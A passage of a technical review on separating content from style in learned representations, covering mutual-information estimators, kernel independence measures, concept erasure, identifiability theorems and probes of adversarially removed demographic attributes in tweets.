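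When digit identity was the factor to remove from MNIST images, the decoder could redraw a handwritten digit as any other digit with the same slant and thickness, although some styles did not transfer from curved digits to straight ones. On census records, newly trained probes recovered gender less often from Moyer and colleagues' codes than from adversarially trained ones. Moyer and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal adversary would work equally well, and that training one may sometimes be easier. It is easier, for example, when a task only needs a classifier, because their method must still train a decoder that can reconstruct the whole input.

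### Estimating the information shared by two codes

When the encoder produces a style code v alongside the content code z, designers can estimate their mutual information, I(z;v), and penalise it. The best-known estimators compare matched and shuffled pairs of codes, as some adversaries do.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the estimator MINE. A network T gives each pair a score, and whatever the scores are,

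I(z;v) ≥ E_matched[ T(z,v) ] − ln E_shuffled[ e^T(z,v) ]

The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(z,v)/(p(z)p(v)), up to an additive constant, so T is trained to maximise the right-hand side. For the earlier pair of codes that share only the identity of one of ten digits, the true mutual information is 3.3 bits. A half-trained network that scores 1 when the codes agree and 0 when they disagree gives 1 − ln(0.1e + 0.9), or 0.84 nats (1.2 bits).

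The exponential lets a few shuffled pairs with high scores dominate the second term. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) attributes the large variance of MINE's estimates to that term. Taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch also biases the gradients. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by including recent batches in the average.

InfoNCE, another estimator, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. A network f receives one content code and K style codes, of which only v₁ comes from the same input:

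I(z;v) ≥ E[ log( e^f(z,v₁) / ( (1/K) Σₖ e^f(z,vₖ) ) ) ]

*Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) explains that, apart from a constant, this is the network's score for picking out the true partner. The true partner is one of the K terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 64 candidates, the ceiling is 6 bits. In return, the estimate varies much less than competing estimates, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) attributes much of its success to this lower variance. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that natural images probably share more information than the estimate can measure with typical batch sizes. The ceiling also matters for minimisation, because if two codes shared 12 bits, an encoder could remove 5 of them while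 a 64-way test still read close to 6.

Both estimators are lower bounds. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, consider this the wrong direction for minimisation and propose an upper bound:

I_CLUB = E_matched[ log p(v|z) ] − E_shuffled[ log p(v|z) ]

The mutual information is the same expression with log p(v) as the second term. For any v, p(v) is the average of p(v|z) over all content codes z, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. CLUB therefore subtracts too little and overestimates the mutual information, unless the codes are independent, in which case both are zero.

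However, p(v|z) is unknown for codes that a network produces, so a second network q(v|z) has to approximate it. Cheng and colleagues state that the resulting estimate "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. It remains one if q describes the matched pairs better than it describes the shuffled pairs. If that condition fails but q is still within a small divergence ε of the truth, the estimate is off by less than ε. If q is a poor model, neither guarantee holds. For example, a q that ignores z gives the same average for matched and shuffled pairs, so the estimate is zero however much information the codes share.

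For each batch, q first learns to predict style codes from content codes, and then the encoder is updated to lower the estimate. Each encoder update makes q out of date, so q must learn again. q therefore acts as an adversary, and if the label s replaces v, q(s|z) is the same network that Xie and colleagues train against their encoder. MINE is even closer to adversarial training, since its network raises the same quantity that the encoder lowers. Sanchez and colleagues went back to an ordinary adversary after training diverged with an estimator in this role. Moyer and colleagues' decoder is not an adversary, because it and the encoder both lower the same loss.

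Cheng and colleagues compared estimators of mutual information on simulated 20-dimensional data with true values between 2.9 and 14.4 bits. The lower bounds mostly underestimated the true value, while CLUB overestimated it but had the smallest overall error. The test favoured CLUB, because the batches of 64 limited InfoNCE to 6 bits and half of the data was Gaussian, the same family as CLUB's inner model.

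Each estimator was also tested in a system that learns from labelled images in one domain and classifies unlabelled images in another. One code holds the content, another holds the domain, and the penalty is the estimated mutual information between them. The table gives the accuracy in the new domain. The "fixed marginal" bound replaces p(v) with a standard normal distribution, and the leave-one-out bound, which *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes, replaces it with an average over the other examples in the batch.

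| Estimator | Type of bound | MNIST to MNIST-M | House numbers to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | lower | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| InfoNCE | lower | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| Fixed marginal | upper | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Leave-one-out | upper | 76.2% | training failed |
| CLUB | upper | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| CLUB, one shuffled pair per example | upper | 94.6% | 90.6% |

Two of the three upper bounds do worse than the lower bounds, so the direction of the bound does not decide the outcome. The version of CLUB that compares each matched pair with a single random shuffled pair is noisier than the full version but does slightly better. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, the approximate q gave better results than the true conditional distribution. They suggest that the noise helps the model generalise. They may be right, in which case CLUB's lead cannot come only from measuring the information more accurately.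 An earlier method without any of these estimators reached 93.5% and 92.6% on the same two tasks.

### How much a finite sample can show

Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE converges to the true value if the network and the sample are large enough, but the sample may have to be enormous. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proves that no method can produce a reliable lower bound larger than roughly the logarithm of N from N samples of an arbitrary distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the necessary sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. A thousand pairs can establish about 10 bits, and 30 bits would require about a billion.

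The limit is most serious early in training, when two codes may share far more information than can be estimated from one batch. Towards the end, when they share only a bit or two, the batch is in principle large enough for an accurate estimate, but the remaining dependence may take a form that the estimator's network has not learned to detect.

### A worked system for text

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, applied a bound of the CLUB type to online reviews. Style here is the sentiment of a sentence, positive or negative, and content is everything else. An encoder turns each sentence x into a style code v of 32 numbers and a content code z of 512, and the training data include a sentiment label s. The objective is to minimise

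I(v;z) − I(z;x) − I(v;s)

Each term has its own network.

1. For I(v;z), a small network predicts the style code from the content code, and the upper bound uses its predictions. Predicting 32 numbers from 512 is easier than the reverse.
2. For I(z;x), a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the content code alone. The better it does, the more the content code must know about the sentence.
3. For I(v;s), a classifier predicts the sentiment from the style code.

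Another decoder rebuilds the sentence from both codes, so the system can later combine the content of one review with the sentiment of another.

The first two terms conflict. The decoder in step 2 has to rebuild the whole sentence, including words like "awful" or "delicious", so training favours content codes that store the sentiment. Only the penalty in step 1 discourages this. Cheng and colleagues therefore start with a small weight on the separation terms and raise it over the first ten passes through the data, once the codes can rebuild sentences.

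The objective is derived from the variation of information, H(v) + H(z) − 2I(v;z), which is a distance between random variables. The first version treated the two codes alike, so nothing in it determined which one should hold the sentiment. The label was added to specify this.

The training set had 250,000 positive and 350,000 negative sentences. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same system without the penalty to measure its effect. They used a separate classifier to check whether each rewritten sentence had the intended sentiment, and a word-overlap score from 0 to 100 to measure how much of the original sentence remained.

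| System | Intended sentiment | Overlap with the original | Distance between positive and negative content codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 79.1% | 27.5 | 0.051 |
| With the penalty | 85.7% | 35.2 | 0.010 |
| Earlier adversarial system | 85.0% | 34.9 | 0.031 |

The penalty clearly matters within this system, but the comparison with John and colleagues' adversarial system is less decisive. The adversarial system's content codes differed three times as much between positive and negative reviews, yet its rewritten sentences were almost as good. The distance in the last column is a statistical measure of how much the two groups of codes differ. Cheng and colleagues report no probe trained on the content codes, so these figures do not show how often a classifier could still recover the sentiment.

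### Counting instead of estimating

The difficulties with p(v|z) arise because the codes are continuous. If a code can take only finitely many values, its joint distribution with a label is a table, and the mutual information is a sum over the table's cells.

*VQ-Style* (Zargarbashi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to human motion. Animators want to keep the path of one walk but give it the style of another, such as a zombie's. The encoder turns a short stretch of motion into a vector, or list of numbers, and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed-size set of learned vectors. It then codes the remainder with a second codebook, what is still left with a third, and so on. The first codebook captures the coarse movement, which serves as content, and the later ones capture finer detail, which serves as style.

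The penalty is the mutual information between the entry chosen from the first codebook and the style label:

Σ p(z,s) log( p(z,s) / (p(z)p(s)) )

The program fills in the table by counting how often each entry occurs with each style in the batch. Choosing only the nearest entry gives no useful gradient, so during training each stretch of motion counts partly towards several entries, with more weight for nearer ones. No inner network has to be updated as the encoder changes. However, the sum treats each entry separately, so the order of entries in a clip of motion could still reveal the style.

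Zargarbashi and colleagues swapped codes between clips from a set of 100 walking styles and used a classifier to check whether the result had the intended style. Accuracy was 55.9% with the codebooks alone and 73.2% with the penalty. A second loss, which groups the style codes of clips with the same label, gave 69.0% alone and 87.5% with the penalty. With the penalty alone, the swapped motion strayed from the original path by an average of 8.1 centimetres, compared with 7.6 without it. The researchers suggest that the penalty may remove parts of the path that depend on style, as parts of a drunk person's path would, but the difference is small compared with the variation between clips.

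### A kernel measure of dependence

For continuous codes there is also a measure of dependence that needs no trained network. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, tests whether inputs with similar codes also tend to have the same label. It requires two similarity functions, known as kernels. For codes, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z−z′‖²/σ²), which is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width σ sets. For labels, l(s,s′) can be 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. With three inputs drawn independently,

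HSIC = E[ k(z,z′) l(s,s′) ] + E[ k(z,z′) ] E[ l(s,s′) ] − 2 E[ k(z,z′) l(s,s″) ]

Take a label with two equally common values and a code that copies it, and let k also be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two inputs match in both code and label half the time, so the first term is 1/2. The second is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The third compares an input's code with that of a second input and its label with that of a third, so both match a quarter of the time, and doubling this gives 1/2. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. If the code is independent of the label, the first term drops to 1/4 and the total is zero.

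With a Gaussian kernel, the exact value of HSIC is zero only when the code and the label are independent, as with mutual information. Away from zero, the two measures can differ widely. Shrinking every code by the same factor removes no information, but it makes the kernel values for all pairs of codes nearly equal and pushes HSIC towards zero. An encoder could lower the penalty this way, so programs that use HSIC as a penalty usually fix the length of the codes.

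A related method compares the codes of different groups directly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) projects codes onto a smaller space in which the sum of the kernel distances between every pair of groups is as small as possible. Xie and colleagues' objection to pairwise penalties applies to this sum, but not to HSIC, which handles all the values of a label in one expression.

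### Erasing an attribute and keeping the rest

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine HSIC with the kind of decoder that Moyer and colleagues use. Their inputs x are codes that a trained language model has already computed, and s is an attribute to erase, such as the gender of the person in a text. An encoder e turns x into an erased code z = e(x), and a decoder d rebuilds x from z and s. The loss is

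‖x − d(e(x), s)‖² + λ HSIC(z, s)

The first term keeps information in the code and the second removes the attribute. The loss omits Moyer and colleagues' compression term because HSIC measures the dependence on s directly. One optimiser trains both networks on this single loss. A pass through a training set of short biographies takes about 1.1 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor when the codes come from the language model BERT.

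Simai and colleagues prove what the ideal solution would contain. Each input is assumed to be x = f(u,s), where s is the attribute, u is everything else, u and s are independent, and no two combinations of u and s give the same x. If the decoder also rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of s, the result follows in a few lines from the identity behind Moyer and colleagues' bound.

1. The identity is I(z;s) = I(z;x) − H(x|s) + H(x|z,s).
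2. Independence makes I(z;s) zero. Perfect reconstruction makes H(x|z,s) zero, since z and s together determine x. Hence I(z;x) = H(x|s).
3. No code that is independent of s can hold more, because H(x|z,s) is never negative.
4. For a given s, x and u determine each other, so H(x|s) = H(u|s). This equals H(u), because u and s are independent.

The code therefore holds H(u) bits about the input, which is everything except the attribute. In the earlier example, that is the 2 bits for the word. The proof covers discrete variables, not continuous ones. If the reconstruction is only approximate, the error in recovering u stays proportionally small, provided that small changes in x never correspond to large changes in u. Neither result shows that training will reach the ideal solution.

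The assumption that u and s are independent often fails. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a code that identifies the profession also carries some information about gender, so no code can fully preserve profession while fully hiding gender. Simai and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one of three hidden quantities depended on the attribute, and they varied the strength of that dependence. Probes for the attribute stayed close to chance however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated quantities remained almost fully recoverable, but the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. When the assumption fails, this loss therefore removes some content along with the attribute.

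The experiment on real data erased gender from the codes of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions. For each setting, a probe with five hidden layers was trained three times to predict gender from the codes, and the best result was counted. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Codes from | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before |
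|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76.3% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 83.4% |

On BERT codes, Obliviator, the best earlier method, kept only 56% profession accuracy at the same gender accuracy, or 61% when trained with profession labels, which Simai and colleagues' method does not use. The LLaMA codes retained more information about profession, but also more about gender. Every method's figures come from the best of five runs, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

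Other probes sometimes recovered more information from the erased codes. On tweets labelled by dialect, where guessing would be right half the time, a neural network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence without a probe. They computed HSIC between the erased codes and the true dialect labels, and compared it with the values for 500 random reorderings of the labels. If code and label were independent, this test would wrongly detect dependence about one time in 20. It detected dependence in none of 20 tests with 1,000 tweets each, in 4 of 20 with 2,000 tweets, and in 13 of 20 with 5,000. A second set of tweets gave 0, 4 and 10. The erased codes are therefore not independent of dialect. HSIC was at least 67 times smaller than for the original codes in both sets, so training approached the solution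 described by the theorem but did not reach it.

### Converting a code to another value of the attribute

Since the decoder takes the attribute as a separate input, it can also be used to change the attribute. Encoding a woman's biography x and decoding it with the label s′ for a man gives d(e(x), s′), which should be a code for the same biography with the gender changed.

A gender classifier trained on the original BERT codes assigned the intended gender to 99.9% of these conversions, and a profession classifier was right for 78.2% of them. Shifting every code by the difference between the average codes for men and women did equally well, with 100.0% and 78.2%, so the nonlinear decoder added little for this task.

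In text generation, conversion broke down at first. Simai and colleagues replaced the internal codes of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at every word, so as to turn toxic text into harmless text. The perplexity of the output, which measures how improbable the unmodified model finds the text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without any change of attribute did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error that built up from word to word. They then kept the original code h and added only the difference that the attribute makes:

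h + β [ d(e(h), s′) − d(e(h), s) ]

With β = 1, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.8. With β = 3, toxicity fell to 0.018 and perplexity rose to 6.9. Three simpler methods reached toxicity scores between 0.076 and 0.095, with outputs about as relevant to the prompt as those at β = 1. The formula steers the output but leaves the information in h unchanged.

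Exact conversion also needs an assumption that erasure does not. Suppose the rest of each input has one of two equally common values, A and B. An encoder could store A as 0 and B as 1 for women, and A as 1 and B as 0 for men. The code would be independent of gender, and a decoder with the gender label could rebuild every input perfectly, but changing the label would turn A into B. Simai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no rearrangement of the values of u leaves their distribution unchanged, which is true of a finite list if no two values are equally likely. The hidden quantities in their artificial data violate this assumption because they follow bell curves, which are symmetric. Conversion still worked on that data, with a squared error of 0.011, against 1.53 for leaving the input unchanged. An encoder that scrambled the values as in the example would satisfy both terms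 of the loss equally well, so the loss can't explain this success. The explanation is probably that trained networks tend to learn simple functions.

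## The case that independence alone cannot separate content from style

The encoder that swaps A and B for one gender satisfies both terms of Simai and colleagues' loss, yet changing the gender label turns A into B. Supporters of a third view argue that this failure is general. Independence is a relation between two codes, and many pairs satisfy it equally well. Adversaries, estimators of mutual information and kernel measures can all enforce it, but none determines which factors end up in which code. Designers need labels, paired examples or assumptions about how the data arise to determine that.

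### Rotating two independent factors

Suppose each image depends on only two numbers, a content factor u and a style factor v. They are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder could output u and v, but it could also rotate them by 45 degrees:

a = (u + v)/√2  b = (u − v)/√2

The new numbers a and b also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal numbers with zero covariance are independent. So a and b are independent too, yet each mixes content with style. The squared correlation between a and u is 1/2, which for normal variables gives a mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − ½) = 0.5 bits. The same calculation applies to the other pairs, so each code holds half a bit about the content and half a bit about the style.

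A decoder can undo the rotation, so it rebuilds every image from a and b as accurately as from u and v. Because a and b are independent, their exact mutual information and HSIC are zero, and an adversary that compares matched and shuffled pairs of the two codes can do no better than chance, even if it is made stronger or given more data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not follow bell curves, because one can convert each factor to a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot tell the true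 factors from the mixtures.

Despite the proof, a method could still succeed in practice, because real images may have structure that it can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these biases must suit the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how well existing biases worked. They compared six methods, all variational autoencoders with a penalty that encourages independent code dimensions, on seven sets of simple images such as sprites, toys and cars. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, then used six scores to compare the codes with the true factors.

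The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably pick out the good runs. Settings chosen on one data set with one score matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data and score. When both the data set and the score changed, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

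The penalties also did not reliably produce independent codes. A variational autoencoder maps each image to a distribution over codes, and the penalties reduced correlations among codes sampled from these distributions. However, researchers normally use the mean of the distribution as the code, and correlations among the means usually rose with the penalty. These experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any later method that uses only images and independence.

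### What makes the answer determinate

Extra information can rule out the rotated codes. If each training image comes with its value of v as a nuisance label, designers can require the content code to be independent of v itself. This rules out both a and b, since each holds half a bit about v. If the images are instead grouped by shared content, designers can require two images with the same u and different v to have the same content code. This also rules out a and b, because they change whenever v changes. The same requirement can be applied to two views of one input that differ only in style. A constant code would meet all these requirements, so the loss also needs a term that keeps information in the code.

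Training on pairs that share content still does not fully determine the style code. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, give the example of two types of car photographed from every angle. An encoder could store the angle correctly for one type and as its mirror image for the other. As in the example with A and B, the code would still be independent and allow perfect reconstruction, but transferring a view from 30 degrees to the left onto the other car would produce a view from 30 degrees to the right. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity and prove that it can arise whenever at least two style values are equally probable, even with unlimited data. In their experiments on synthetic images, it often did not appear.

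### A guarantee for altered copies

Grouped images can be hard to collect, but a program can make a second view of any image by cropping, recolouring or rotating it. Such alterations are known as augmentations. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that training on these pairs can recover the content, under four main assumptions:

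1. A smooth function with a smooth inverse generates each image from content c and style s, so the image determines both.
2. The probability density of c and s is positive almost everywhere, so essentially all combinations can occur.
3. The second view has exactly the same content as the first.
4. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to the old one.

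The variables must also be continuous, and the designers must know how many of them belong to the content. Content and style need not be independent, and content may even cause style. The encoder g keeps each number in its code between 0 and 1 and minimises

E[ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² ] − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views and H is the entropy of the code. Style in the code would make the two views differ and raise the first term. Dropping content would leave the code less evenly spread than it could be, which lowers the entropy. The best encoder therefore stores all of the content and none of the style. InfoNCE approximates this loss when it has many examples to compare, because it pulls the codes of matching views together and pushes those of other images apart.

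The guarantee is that the content block is separated from the style block. Individual factors within the content block may still be mixed, as u and v were.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables. A regression on the codes explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. It explained 7% of the variation in style when all variables were independent, and 80% when style depended on content. The 80% could come from a code that held only content, because content then predicts much of the style. In another setting, style variables depended on one another but not on content, and the regression still explained 37% of the variation in style. That code must have held some style, so training had not fully reached the solution in the theorem.

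The size of the code also matters. When the code had too few dimensions, it held only a mixture of the content. When it had too many, the encoder used the extra ones to encode style, which raises the entropy.

### When an augmentation changes content

Since the theorem defines content as whatever the two views always share, what counts as content depends on the choice of augmentations. An encoder trained on recoloured photographs of fruit would learn to discard colour, even though colour is needed to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones.

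It can also be hard to alter one factor at a time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and hues. They made second views either by changing a factor and re-rendering the scene or by altering the finished image. The table gives a classifier's accuracy in predicting the kind of object from the code, and the share of variation in the other two factors that a regression explains.

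| How the two views differ | Kind of object | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hues, rendered again | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 61% | 1% |
| Small crops | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 69% | 2% |
| Image rotation | 33% | 17% | 99% |

With small crops alone, the encoder could match the two views by their background colour. It encoded that colour perfectly, but the kind of object could be predicted only at the chance rate of one in seven. Colour distortion removed this shortcut, and accuracy in predicting the kind of object rose to 100%. Rotating a finished image changes the object's position as well as its orientation, so it may discard more information than its designer intends.

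In medical scans, the lost content may include signs of disease. Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, point out that cropping a scan or changing its intensity can hide subtle signs that a diagnosis depends on. An encoder trained to give both views the same code then learns to ignore those signs. Their encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each view, and the loss divides the squared difference between the means by the variances. Quadrupling both variances cuts the penalty for the same mismatch to a quarter, so uncertain views don't have to match as closely. They report better segmentation and classification of scans than with earlier methods. The method reduces the pressure to discard content, but it doesn't identify which differences matter for diagnosis.

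### Letting content and style depend on each other

Factors in real data often depend on one another. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the common objection that penalizing dependence suppresses real causal links between factors. The theorem about altered copies allows such links but needs paired views.

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, do without pairs. Their training images have only a domain label, such as cat, dog or wild animal. Content is what the domains share, such as the pose of the head, and style is what differs, such as the breed. In place of statistical independence, they assume that a small change in content and a small change in style move the image in perpendicular directions. If the columns of J_c and J_s list how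 every pixel responds to each content and style variable, the condition is

J_cᵀ J_s = 0

Breed and pose can satisfy this condition even if they are correlated in the data, because it concerns only how the pixels change when either breed or pose changes.

The theorem also requires the styles to vary enough between domains. Any set of content–style combinations that is not defined by content alone must be more probable in one domain than in another. A model that reproduces the distribution of images in every domain then recovers the content, even without perpendicular directions. The perpendicular condition is for recovering the style. If it holds only approximately, the model still recovers the content, but traces of content may remain in the style code.

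Ordinary images can violate the condition. Enlarging a bright disc on a dark background and raising its brightness both lighten the pixels along its blurred rim, so the two changes are not quite perpendicular.

Timilsina and colleagues tested their system on animal faces by giving an animal from one domain a style from another. It scored 7.1 on FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, against 10.5 for an earlier system that assumes independence. On human faces the scores were 12.9 and 24.6. FID measures image quality rather than separation. The sample images are more direct evidence of separation, though they are only selected examples. When the pose changed and the style code stayed fixed, the new system generated the same animal, while the earlier one generated a lion, a wolf and a leopard. Without the perpendicularity penalty, the new system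 also changed the species. The new system is still trained against an adversary, but that adversary compares generated images with real ones and does not try to detect style in a code.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) use neither pairs nor domain labels. They assume that each factor moves the image at right angles to all the others, and that some technical conditions hold. They prove that the images determine the factors, up to their order and scale of measurement, if the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve. The restriction on bell curves is necessary because if u and v move the image at right angles and by equal amounts, so do the rotated a and b. For dependent factors, the proof requires every combination of values to be possible.

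Simon and colleagues' result is better read as supplying one of the assumptions that Locatello and colleagues said were necessary, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that separation without labels is impossible. No one can confirm from images alone that the true factors act at right angles, and someone must still decide which of the recovered factors are style.

### Designing augmentations to separate single factors

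Smith (2026) shows in *Variance Fingerprints* how augmentations can separate factors within the content block, such as a shape's horizontal and vertical position. For each source image, the program picks a strength s, records it, and makes several views by shifting the shape at random. The horizontal shifts have variance eˢ and the vertical shifts e²ˢ. If an encoder stores the sum and difference of the positions, each divided by √2, its coordinates have covariance (eˢ − e²ˢ)/2. This is zero when s = 0 but about −2.3 when s = 1. Only the unmixed coordinates stay uncorrelated across images with different strengths.

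Smith proves that this identifies each factor up to order, scale and shift if the variances of different factors respond to the strengths at different rates. Factors with the same rate can still be mixed with each other. The proof also assumes that the factors are normal and independent for each source image, that different codes always give different images, and that the images and strengths vary enough.

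In a test on simple shapes, the average correlation between each coordinate and its matching factor was 0.84 when the strength was the same for every image, 0.93 when it varied moderately, and 0.58 when it varied most. The factors were about equally predictable from the whole code in the first two cases, so moderate variation changed how the code arranged the information rather than how much it held. Smith had to know the factors in advance to design the shifts and did not test natural images.

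### Separation built into the model

Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, separate the identity of an object from its pose with class labels and no adversary. (They use the word "content" for the pose.) Their system, LORD, starts without an encoder. It learns one content code for each class and one style code for each image, adjusting the codes directly along with the decoder. The loss for image i, with class code e and style code v, is

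‖G(e, vᵢ + noise) − xᵢ‖ + λ‖vᵢ‖²

where G is the decoder. All images of a car share the same content code, so it cannot describe the pose in any one of them. The fixed noise and the penalty on large values limit what the style code can store, which discourages it from repeating the car's identity. Afterwards, two encoders learn to predict these codes from images, so that the system can handle new ones.

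Gabbay and Hoshen compared LORD with four earlier systems on pictures of 183 car models. They trained classifiers to recover the car from the style code and the pose from the content code.

| System | Car from style code | Pose from content code |
|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues (adversarial) | 91% | 82% |
| DrNet (adversarial) | 26% | 68% |
| Cycle-VAE (non-adversarial) | 8% | 80% |
| ML-VAE (merges codes within a group) | 77% | 96% |
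| LORD | below 1% | 1% |
| Chance | below 1% | 1% |

When an encoder produced the style codes from the start, a classifier could identify the car from them 22% of the time, even though this version had a slightly lower loss than LORD. The loss therefore cannot explain LORD's better separation. Gabbay and Hoshen attribute it to LORD's random initial style codes, which contain no information about the car. Even an untrained encoder passes on some of this information, which training then has to remove.

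A contrastive loss can also replace an adversary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, start from SCFlow, a reversible model that merges the content of one image with the style of another and runs backwards to separate them. Reversibility did not prevent leakage between content and style, so they added a loss that pulls together codes with the same content or style label and pushes the others apart. Accuracy in matching the separated codes to text descriptions rose from 49% to 77% for content and from 60% to 89% for style. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of molecules and materials, where the training task did more to separate geometry from chemical composition than the symmetries built into the network.

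### Which methods the impossibility result covers

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that the result does not apply to most of their methods, because Locatello and colleagues restrict it to factors that are "not observable at all". When Xie and colleagues train an adversary to identify the lighting, the adversary learns from the true lighting labels, and a rotated code would give it half a bit of information about the lighting. The same reply applies to Ganin and Lempitsky's domain labels, and to the direct penalties of Moyer and colleagues and of Simai and colleagues.

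The reply is correct, and what matters is the information a method uses, not whether it has an adversary.

| Training uses | What this can determine | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Images and independence between codes | The codes are independent | Which factors each code contains |
| A nuisance label | The code is free of the labelled factor | How the code arranges everything else, including unlabelled nuisance factors |
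| Class labels, or groups that share content | The content code | The style code, up to the reference ambiguity |

All six methods in Locatello and colleagues' study belong in the first row, including FactorVAE, which enforces independence with an adversary. The systems of Mathieu and colleagues, Nemeth, and Gabbay and Hoshen belong in the last row. Mathieu and colleagues' adversary would not detect a mirrored viewpoint, because the swapped image would still be a realistic picture of the right class.

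An adversary that compares matched and shuffled codes, or a penalty on their mutual information, can make the codes independent without separating content from style if nothing else distinguishes the codes. Sanchez and colleagues use pairs of images to distinguish them, and Cheng and colleagues use sentiment labels.

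## Does an adversary that guesses at chance show that the information is gone?

A nuisance label specifies which factor training should remove from the content code, but it doesn't show whether training succeeded. An adversary may guess at chance because the information is gone or because it failed to detect it. If a new probe then predicts the label better than chance, the adversary missed information that was still in the code.

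### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this check on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates its code after each word. The final code feeds a task classifier and, through a gradient reversal layer, an adversary. The classifier and the adversary each have one hidden layer of the same size.

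One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis and user names from the tweets. The attributes to hide were race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels come from a corpus that infers them from the tweet writer's location and choice of words, so they mostly distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. Task labels and attributes were balanced, so a random guess at an attribute would be right half the time.

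After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for race on the emoji task was right 49.0% of the time. A new probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The other combinations of task and attribute also leaked:

| Task and attribute | Probe without adversary | Probe after adversarial training | Task accuracy without adversary | Task accuracy with adversary |
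|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The formula 1 − H₂(e) converts these accuracies into minimum amounts of information. For race, the minimum fell from 0.06 to 0.01 bits on the emoji task and from 0.14 to 0.05 bits on the mention task, out of a possible 1 bit. Adversarial training removed most, but not all, of what this kind of probe could use. The remainder is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 tweets in the test set, the standard error is half a percentage point, so 56.0% is 12 standard errors above guessing.

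Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had failed to remove the attributes even from the tweets it was trained on, not just from new ones. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, where accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%.

### Whether the leak extends beyond the sample

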